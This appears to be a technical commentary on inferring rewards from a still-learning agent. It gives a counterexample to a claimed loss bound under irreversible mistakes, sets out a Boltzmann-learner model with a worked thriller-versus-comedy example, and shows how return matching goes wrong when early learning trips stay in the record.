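With several states, the paper claims that the loss is at most |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. This bound can't hold if mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one. The learner may choose correctly at once, but the predictor has to guess before seeing anything and may lose nearly T.

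The second model is a Boltzmann learner whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The predictor now infers the rewards from how often the learner makes each choice. If β = 1 and a viewer chooses thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, thrillers are worth about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more. When the learner's total error grows like √T, the predictor's does too, up to logarithmic factors, so the average error tends to zero. The predictor has to know β, and the bound is poor when some choices are rare, because it is divided by the smallest choice probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave some questions as conjectures, including whether a Boltzmann learner also permits a guarantee on the loss from acting on the predictions.

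Return matching has its own problem when the expert is still learning, because the record mixes early attempts with later ones. Suppose the first 100 of the 1,153 trips returned 0 while the driver was learning, and all the others returned 5. The record would then differ from the driver's current returns by 0.43, more than the 0.4 budgeted for sampling error. An imitator that matches the record would keep failing on about 9% of trips. Replacing the first 100 trips with new ones solves this, as long as the driver has stopped improving.
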